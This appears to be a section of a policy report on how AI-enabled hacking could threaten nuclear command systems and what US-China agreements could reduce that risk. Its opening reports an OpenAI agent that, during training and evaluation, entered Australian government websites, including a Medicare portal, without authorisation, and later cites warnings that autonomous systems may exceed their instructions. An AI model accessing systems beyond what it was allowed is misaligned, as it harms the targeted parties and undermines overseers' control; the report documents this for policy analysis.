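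In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation, and apologises for how it handled its response. The incident involved no nuclear or military system. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not believe at that stage that the agent had accessed personal information.

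The breach is good evidence that an agent with a harmless task can commit what looks like a hostile act against a foreign government. It provides little evidence about whether such an agent could enter a nuclear command network, because a statistics website on the public internet is a far easier target. Military agents would probably also run under different controls, which might be stricter than a company's. But these agents would have permission to break into some systems, and a mistake about the limits of that permission could be more serious.

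The delay in explaining the breaches matters more for a nuclear crisis than the damage they did. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the June breaches in August and told the Australian authorities only in September, through a general email address. OpenAI, which ran the agent, therefore gave the innocent explanation about three months late. If the agent had been a modified open-weight model on a private server, there might have been no company to provide one.

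As an American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect Washington of planning an attack. China would find it much harder to accept that an American agent had entered a military network by mistake, particularly if the agent had got past several barriers. Persistence is normally a sign of intent in a human intruder, but an AI agent may only be trying to finish its task.

In *US v China* (2026), a Straits Times opinion article published a week after the news broke, Cory Alpert wrote that the breach raised the prospect of hostile actions taken without a political decision. Earlier in September, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution had warned that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the victim might be unable to tell this from a deliberate attack. The Australian case was a real example of part of what she described,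 though it involved only a civilian system and a friendly government.

### Why most cyber operations have not escalated

States have been breaking into one another's networks for decades, and no known intrusion has started a war. Buchanan and Cunningham review studies of real incidents, surveys and simulations, and find little connection between cyberattacks and escalation. One explanation is that most attacks do too little damage to be worth fighting over. They are also bloodless and often secret, so leaders face less public pressure to respond.

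The American response to Moonlight Maze, a Russian operation against unclassified US networks in 1998 and 1999, fits this pattern. The deputy defense secretary told Congress in a classified briefing that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war", but the government's response was limited to hacking back into Russian computers to gather intelligence.

Survey experiments support the same conclusion. When Americans read about attacks with the same effects, they were less willing to support retaliation if the attacker had used hacking rather than physical force. These experiments are useful because they separate the method of attack from the amount of damage. Schneider and the political scientist Sarah Kreps suggest that cyber operations may not provoke the same emotions as more visible uses of power, as Schneider recounts in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*. But survey respondents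 know what the attack did, whereas a leader who finds an intruder in a nuclear network has to imagine what the intruder might do next.

Surveys of the public also cannot show how officials would behave together in a real emergency. Harding (2025) describes three war games at the think tank CSIS in which American policymakers faced a large, deadly cyberattack on the United States and were dangerously confused about how to respond. Confusion does not necessarily lead to escalation and may even delay it, but it makes officials less likely to interpret an ambiguous intrusion quickly and accurately. In the war game with 580 players, fear of a vulnerability mostly encouraged restraint about nuclear weapons, though players were told about their vulnerability in advance.

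A more serious gap in the historical record is the lack of any publicly acknowledged case in which an intrusion was found in a launch network while two nuclear powers were close to fighting each other. Researchers have observed many intrusions in peacetime and some in wars, but Buchanan and Cunningham noted in 2020 that the United States had not had a military crisis with China or Russia since those countries developed their cyber forces in the mid-2000s. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has since added years of heavy hacking without nuclear use, but Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and the United States has not fought Russia directly.

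Buchanan and Cunningham conclude that the risk "cannot be dismissed", but accept that leaders might well choose restraint. They found that American officials recognised how easily spying could look like preparation for an attack. Chinese writings recognised the difficulty of telling the two apart but did not discuss how it could cause escalation. Acton and colleagues argued in 2018 that leaders who think inadvertent escalation is unlikely do less to prevent it in peacetime, and may be more inclined in war to assume that an ambiguous event was deliberate.

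### What the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 can teach

These three Cold War false alarms are the best evidence that people can resist acting on a frightening nuclear warning. In each case, people could check the warning against an independent source, as Stanislav Petrov did with the Soviet ground radars in 1983.

In the invented example, suppose that the warning link has failed and the leader puts the chance of an attack at 31%. The radars then show no missiles. If the radars would miss only 10% of real attacks, and show no missiles 99% of the time when there is no attack, the probability drops to about 4%. But if the leader fears that the attacker has also hacked the radars, and thinks they would miss 60% of real attacks, it drops only to 22%.

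Clear radar screens would also be weaker evidence that no attack was under way if an attacker disabled the command system before launching any missiles. Petrov's other argument, that the attack was too small to be real, would be equally hard to apply, because a clever attacker might use only a single piece of malware in the right place. An officer could still look for other signs of war, such as submarines leaving port or bombers moving to new bases, but in a serious crisis some of those signs would probably be present anyway.

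A false missile warning also becomes evident within about half an hour, when no warheads arrive. Acton points out that a suspected cyberattack has no such deadline. Engineers can search a network for weeks without proving that it is clean, and the suspicion may affect how people interpret every malfunction that follows. He adds that operators might blame hackers for an ordinary fault if they would otherwise take the blame themselves.

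An intrusion can also leave a leader more time to decide than a missile warning, which forces a choice before the missiles land. An intrusion by itself destroys no silos and kills no one, so a government with submarines at sea can disconnect the affected equipment, use its backups and wait. The restraint shown during the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 is therefore most likely to carry over to a large nuclear power that discovers one intrusion and still trusts its other sensors. It is a much weaker guide to how a state with a small arsenal would act if it lost several links within an hour during a war, when it would have little time to investigate and each new fault would make an attack seem more likely.

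## What governments could agree on

The United States and China have started to make official commitments about military AI, but no published commitment forbids hacking a nuclear command system. American and Chinese experts have proposed rules that would restrict such attacks, but they disagreed about those rules even before AI models could find serious software flaws.

### What Washington and Beijing have accepted

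In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Shanahan finds this consensus encouraging but notes that it is not binding.

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi both endorsed "strategic stability". Liu compared the two governments' accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and concluded that they meant different things by the term.

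In September, American officials proposed a system for reporting AI-related security incidents when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York (Lonergan, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). After Xi visited the White House later that month, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls AI "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for it. The quoted passages do not define an incident or mention nuclear command.

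Lonergan classifies these steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary arrangements that help rivals communicate and understand each other better. They include no verification or enforcement, and she does not expect them to slow AI development or change the balance of power.

The most recent commitment came from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen in November, where, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). After returning from the talks, Bessent told CNBC that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Neither side has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge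 of military AI*).

### Human control over launches does not cover hacking

Suppose an American general orders an intrusion into China's command network, using an exploit that an AI model found, and the intrusion stops Xi's launch order from reaching his missiles. Neither government would have broken the 2024 statement, because a human ordered the attack and both presidents kept sole authority over their nuclear weapons. But China would have lost its ability to retaliate.

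RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that the 2024 statement covers decisions to use nuclear weapons, but not the use of AI elsewhere in a country's own command system. The two presidents also did not agree on protecting that system from another country's AI. A leader could keep the final decision but base it on warning data that a hacker had changed.

The Shenzhen understanding is broader because it concerns military action in general. It might forbid an AI agent from attacking a command network on its own initiative, but it would allow an attack that a person had approved. A quiet break-in during peacetime might not count as a "major military action".

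Several other proposals deal with hacking more directly, and each addresses a different danger:

| Proposal | Danger it could reduce | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge not to hack nuclear command systems | Blocked launch orders, and spying that looks like an attack | Secret cheating |
| Human approval for any such attack | An AI agent starting a crisis by itself | Attacks that people approve |
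| Separate nuclear and conventional networks | A conventional attack that damages nuclear links | Deliberate attacks on the nuclear network |
| Incident hotline | An accident or a third party's intrusion mistaken for an attack | Lies and unanswered calls |
| Defensive access to models | Flaws that a rival could find first | Other uses of the same models |
| Limits on model capabilities | Growing doubt about what a rival can find | Flaws already found, and secret models |

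### The 2021 US-Chinese study

The 2021 study by Levite and colleagues contains the most detailed plan for restraint. Teams from the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies worked on it for four years and consulted experts from the US and Chinese governments. They focused on preventing inadvertent escalation because they thought neither country was likely to hold back if its leaders had deliberately chosen a large war and were considering nuclear weapons.

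Their most ambitious idea was a pledge not to hack the core of each other's nuclear command systems, even to spy. Governments could still collect intelligence on nuclear forces by other means. The pledge could take several forms:

- Both governments agree on a general description of what is off limits, such as command posts, warning satellites and radars, nuclear weapons, the links between them and their power supplies.
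- Each government gives the other a list of particular systems that it wants protected.
- Neither government shares a list, but each tells the other when it finds an intruder in a core system. The suspected intruder must withdraw immediately or give a reassuring explanation. If it was not responsible, it can help find out who was.

An agreement that doesn't list the systems it covers requires the least disclosure, but whenever a government complained about an intrusion, it would reveal to the intruder that it had noticed and that the system was important.

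Any of these pledges could be limited to peacetime. Even then, a state that kept its pledge would begin a war without the access it needed for a precise attack, so its military planners would probably object.

The American and Chinese sides differed on several questions:

| Question | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| A pledge not to hack core nuclear command systems | Inadvisable or impractical | Generally welcome |
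| Controlling hackers who are third parties | A shared interest that would build trust | Not feasible in the political climate |
| How to build trust | Take concrete steps first | Establish trust before tackling disputes |
| What the other side should admit | China has offensive cyber capabilities | American cyber strategy could threaten China's second strike |
| Official talks on hacking and nuclear command | Necessary and valuable | Mostly in favour, but worried that the stronger side would gain more |

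The disagreement over the pledge reflected the military balance. The American experts assumed that China would start any conflict, and they wanted to keep the ability to hack its missile forces. The Chinese experts thought restraint would reduce the pressure on China to build more weapons and keep them on higher alert. They also doubted that China could attack American nuclear command as effectively as the United States could attack China's, so China had less to give up. If AI has since improved China's chances of a successful attack, Chinese planners may now be less willing to make the same pledge.

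American participants preferred steps that each government could take privately. Washington could commission classified studies of how malware aimed at China might spread to other systems or alarm Chinese officials. It could also hold exercises for its cyber operators, nuclear officers and policymakers together. Levite and colleagues thought China would benefit from doing the same. In the meantime, each government could declare that it would treat interference with its nuclear command as a grave threat, and that it understood the other would too.

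The study also considered a promise not to attack satellites that are especially important for nuclear command. Both governments could then avoid defining where a command system begins and ends. They could even ban false signals but permit jamming, since a false signal might look like a nuclear attack.

Governments could also promise to take responsibility for hackers who work under their direction, operate from their territory or use capabilities they developed, and for allies they can influence. Downloadable AI models have made this promise harder to keep. If a model counts as a capability, the country that produced it would be responsible for anyone who hacks with a copy, but it cannot control everyone who has one.

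Jiang (2026) writes in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that US-Chinese policy did not reflect the points made in the dialogue behind the study.

### Sisson's and Jiang's proposals

Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published in September 2026, presents an American perspective from Melanie Sisson and a Chinese one from Tianjiao Jiang. Both took part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. AsiaOne describes each author's proposals separately.

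Sisson proposes that only humans be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would prohibit AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems on its own, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. He wants the two countries to define "meaningful human control" together, because otherwise each could use the phrase to justify a different amount of machine autonomy.

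Both sets of proposals are therefore meant to stop a machine from starting an attack on nuclear command. As AsiaOne reports them, neither would stop a government from ordering one. This makes them easier for Washington to accept than the 2021 pledge, but they would do little to reassure a state that fears losing its second strike.

Sisson's rule would also need to specify which humans could approve an attack, because a junior officer may know nothing about how a nuclear rival would react. Levite and colleagues suggested a stricter standard, under which a wartime attack on nuclear command would need approval at the same level as the use of nuclear weapons. They added that leaders could accept responsibility for such attacks even when they had not expressly authorised them.

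Any approval would have to limit where the operation could go next. An officer might authorise an AI agent to enter a supplier's network, and the agent might follow a connection into a nuclear system that nobody meant to touch. In a civilian example, OpenAI's agent in the Australian Medicare portal went where nobody had told it to go.

In his own paper from May, Jiang goes further than in his September proposals and asks both countries to explore a commitment not to attack AI systems inside each other's nuclear command, including by corrupting their data. Taken literally, this would protect new AI tools but not older equipment such as radios, so the broader 2021 pledge would do more to protect each country's ability to retaliate. Jiang also wants to keep nuclear weapons off unmanned platforms, beginning in disputed areas such as the Taiwan Strait.

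He reports that some Chinese experts think a promise of no first use would solve much of the problem, because a state that only retaliates needs a simpler command system and has more time to decide. The American experts in the 2021 study considered such promises questionable and impossible to verify.

Sisson's and Jiang's proposals partly repeat the disagreement of 2021. Sisson would restrict how a country may start an attack, while Jiang, especially in his May paper, would put more targets off limits. Jiang attributes Chinese distrust partly to America's "left-of-launch" strategy, which aims to disable missiles before they take off, including by hacking their command systems. A rule against autonomous attacks would still allow that strategy. Neither government has publicly endorsed the September proposals.

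### Hotlines that may go unanswered

Jiang's proposed military hotline would let one government tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. It could help after a suspicious intrusion, but not against a hidden exploit, because the victim would not know to call.

Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that the existing US-Chinese military crisis line is useful. AsiaOne reports that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls after a suspected Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. Freeman writes that low-ranking Chinese officers have little freedom to act and that nobody wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response, which "may take days if not longer".

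Even a prompt answer may not be informative. In a hypothetical case, a government finds an intruder in its command network and thinks there is a 30% chance that the intruder is preparing an attack. It calls its rival, which denies hostile intent. If a peaceful government would issue this denial 95% of the time and a hostile one 90% of the time, the denial should lower the estimate only to 29%.

Suppose instead that the government asks its rival for the technical details needed to remove the intruder's code. A peaceful rival might provide them 60% of the time and a hostile one only 10%. If the rival provides them, the chance of an attack falls to about 7%. If it refuses or does not answer, the chance rises to 49%. A hotline can therefore make a crisis worse if one side expects a quick answer and the other's bureaucracy cannot give one.

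Freeman's objection is most serious for an exchange between automated systems that lasts minutes. It matters less if a government discovers old spyware and can wait several days. The two countries could also agree in advance to let duty officers confirm, without waiting for their leaders, that they have received a message and started an investigation. Regular test calls would show whether anyone answers, though not whether anyone would in a crisis. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency.

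Hotlines also need to keep working during the failures that governments would use them to explain. Jiang mentions CATALINK, an Institute for Security and Technology project to build a resilient communications system, as a model for emergencies in which a cyberattack has disabled power or communications. Such a line would need a reliable way to authenticate messages, because a forged reassurance or threat could be worse than no message.

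A line between Washington and Beijing would not include Russia or North Korea. Jiang suggests China could discuss AI and nuclear risks with Pakistan, and the United States could do the same with India and possibly North Korea and Israel. These talks could matter more than their low diplomatic profile suggests, because a state with a small arsenal and few backups has less room for a mistake.

### Separating nuclear and conventional networks

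Hotlines help governments discuss a mistake after it has happened. Putting nuclear and conventional communications on separate networks would make one kind of mistake less likely, because an enemy could then attack the conventional network without cutting nuclear links. A country could do this without a treaty, but it would have to tell its rival something about the separation to get the full benefit.

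Jiang proposes that the United States and China explore how to distinguish equipment with both nuclear and civilian or conventional uses, and avoid attacks on it that could cause misunderstandings. A description of the nuclear network could help someone attack it, but naming a general category, such as early-warning satellites, would reveal less than listing ground stations and software.

Even complete separation would not protect a network from deliberate attack. In Schneider's comparison, a purely nuclear network with a few large hubs is the most tempting target for a planned first strike. Both countries would therefore need to add enough backups when they separate their networks, which would be very expensive. For equipment they cannot afford to duplicate, a promise not to attack it may be the only realistic option.

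### Sharing models or limiting them

If American models can find flaws that Chinese ones miss, giving China access to them could help it repair its command system. But China could also use them to search American software for flaws, and its armed forces would be unwise to send secret code to an American company. They would need a copy of the model on their own computers, which the US government would almost certainly refuse to provide.

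The two countries could share the results instead. An American company that found a flaw in a common operating system could tell the developer, who would release a patch to everyone. Chinese engineers could check the patch without access to the model. This would not fix flaws in custom-built nuclear equipment, but it could remove flaws in commercial software that both armed forces use.

Levite and colleagues noted that the two countries' computer emergency response teams, which coordinate responses to cyberattacks, already had a channel between them. Participants agreed that these teams could share more information about threats with strategic consequences, but doubted that politics at the time would allow it. The teams could still exchange warnings about criminals and other third parties without revealing anything about nuclear command.

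A limit on AI capabilities would prevent companies from building models that are so good at hacking in the first place. But because hacking skill comes with programming skill, a limit strict enough to matter could hold back much of an industry that both governments consider central to their rivalry. Lonergan quotes Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins" and notes that China's latest five-year plan gives AI a central place.

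China also argues that AI safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers, according to AsiaOne. It would probably see a limit set at today's level as a way to preserve America's lead. Washington would worry that China was secretly keeping a better model. A limit on future models would also not fix the flaws that existing models had already found.

Limits on the missiles, sensors and interceptors that an attacker would also need might be more practical, because inspectors can see some of that hardware. An agreement to limit missile defences would leave command systems as vulnerable as before, but it would make a successful disarming strike less likely.

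### What inspectors could not check

Inspectors can count missiles, but a government that promised to destroy an exploit could secretly keep a copy. It also could not show the exploit to an inspector without revealing the flaw it uses.

A promise not to hack would also be difficult to verify. Usually only the victim could notice a break-in, and to convince anyone else, it might have to reveal how it caught the intruder. Letting foreign inspectors search its command network for the intruder would give them the knowledge an attacker needs.

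Intelligence services would also be tempted to cheat, because access to a rival's command system might give early warning of an attack. Levite and colleagues observe that governments that prepare in case deterrence fails are especially reluctant to give up a useful offensive capability. They conclude that each country would find it extremely difficult to prove its own restraint or verify the other's.

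AI models add to these difficulties because they have so many civilian uses. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and estimate how much computing a company used, but they could not learn from this what code its models had examined. Jiang acknowledges that his measures fall "far short" of credible and verifiable assurances, but thinks doing nothing would be worse.

### Promises that work without inspection

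Some commitments are worth keeping even if a rival cheats. A president has good reason to want to know before subordinates break into another country's nuclear command system, whatever that country's president does. Levite and colleagues recommend that each government review cyber operations for:

- how foreign and domestic audiences might react if they discovered the operation;
- whether the code might spread or someone might reuse it against other targets;
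- whether an authorised chain of command controls the operation;
- what intelligence the country could lose if its rival noticed;
- whether the operation is legal.

Each country could do this in complete secrecy. If the two governments also described their procedures to each other, they might be somewhat reassured that no junior officer could start a crisis alone. Neither could verify the other's description, but leaders have little reason to lie about wanting control over their own forces.

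Better defences also work without a rival's cooperation. Participants in the 2021 study suggested that the United States could accept some Chinese improvements as stabilising, such as more backup power, less reliance on computers and fewer connections to the internet. One Chinese participant distinguished measures that protect a country's own system from measures meant to offset a rival's nuclear capability. Protective measures should alarm a rival less, especially if the country explains them before a crisis. Jiang also recommends that each country carry out its own fail-safe reviews and share whatever lessons it can.

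A public pledge not to hack nuclear command is harder to trust without inspection, but it could still be useful. An official who opposed a dangerous operation could cite the pledge, and a government caught breaking it would suffer politically. However, the pledge might also make a discovered intrusion more frightening, because the victim would wonder why its rival had risked breaking a promise just to spy. The 2021 procedure for notifying a suspected intruder and asking it to withdraw would help by giving the intruder a way to back down, although the victim could not be sure that the intruder had removed every copy of its code.

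The most dependable commitments are therefore mostly about preventing accidents. A government can require its own leaders' approval, strengthen its own network and answer its telephone without trusting anyone else. Only stronger defences would do much to reduce the fear that a rival has secretly found a way to block retaliation.

### Do frontier models belong in nuclear talks?

Nuclear talks have traditionally dealt with whether states believe their nuclear forces could survive and receive orders, and frontier models affect that belief. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) include second-strike credibility among the risks they assess in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*. Jamestown's *Experts See Risk and Reward* describes Chinese experts' concern that AI-enabled cyber systems could threaten the survival of China's nuclear forces. If negotiators discussed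 only warheads and missiles, they might agree on numbers without addressing a new and growing source of fear.

China's government is already organised to discuss AI and nuclear weapons together. According to AsiaOne, the Foreign Ministry's arms-control department handles both, while Washington divides AI policy among several agencies. An American team would have to combine officials who understand AI models with officers who understand nuclear operations, and bringing them together could be useful even if the talks achieved little.

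The main practical objection to including frontier models in nuclear talks is that the talks are already difficult. New START has no successor, the United States and China disagree about what strategic stability means, and Washington has not accepted mutual vulnerability as the basis of its relationship with Beijing. Adding frontier models could bring in arguments about chips, trade and commercial secrets, and each country could hold up progress on one subject to win concessions on another. Negotiations also take years, and the models under discussion might be out of date within months.

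Another objection is that governments would have to reveal too much. A Chinese official who asked for protection from a particular kind of attack might show American hackers where to look. An American official who explained why a certain attack was impossible might help China fix a different flaw. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former officials' view that AI safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. They meant this as a reason for Washington to take part, but it also gives Beijing a good reason to say little.

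Levite and colleagues thought governments could hold a dialogue without revealing secrets if they kept it general. Officials could discuss what kinds of intrusion would alarm them, who must approve an operation and how to report an accident, without naming a system or an exploit. They would not need to agree on how capable an AI model is allowed to be, since the same rules would apply to an intrusion by a human, a simple program or the most advanced AI.

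The AI dialogue announced in September is probably a better place to start than a treaty negotiation on nuclear weapons, provided that nuclear officers take part. It could discuss hacking of command systems separately and leave commercial competition to other officials. If the two countries later negotiate over missiles and missile defences, they will also need to consider how AI affects survivability, because a state that doubts its launch orders would get through is unlikely to accept fewer weapons.
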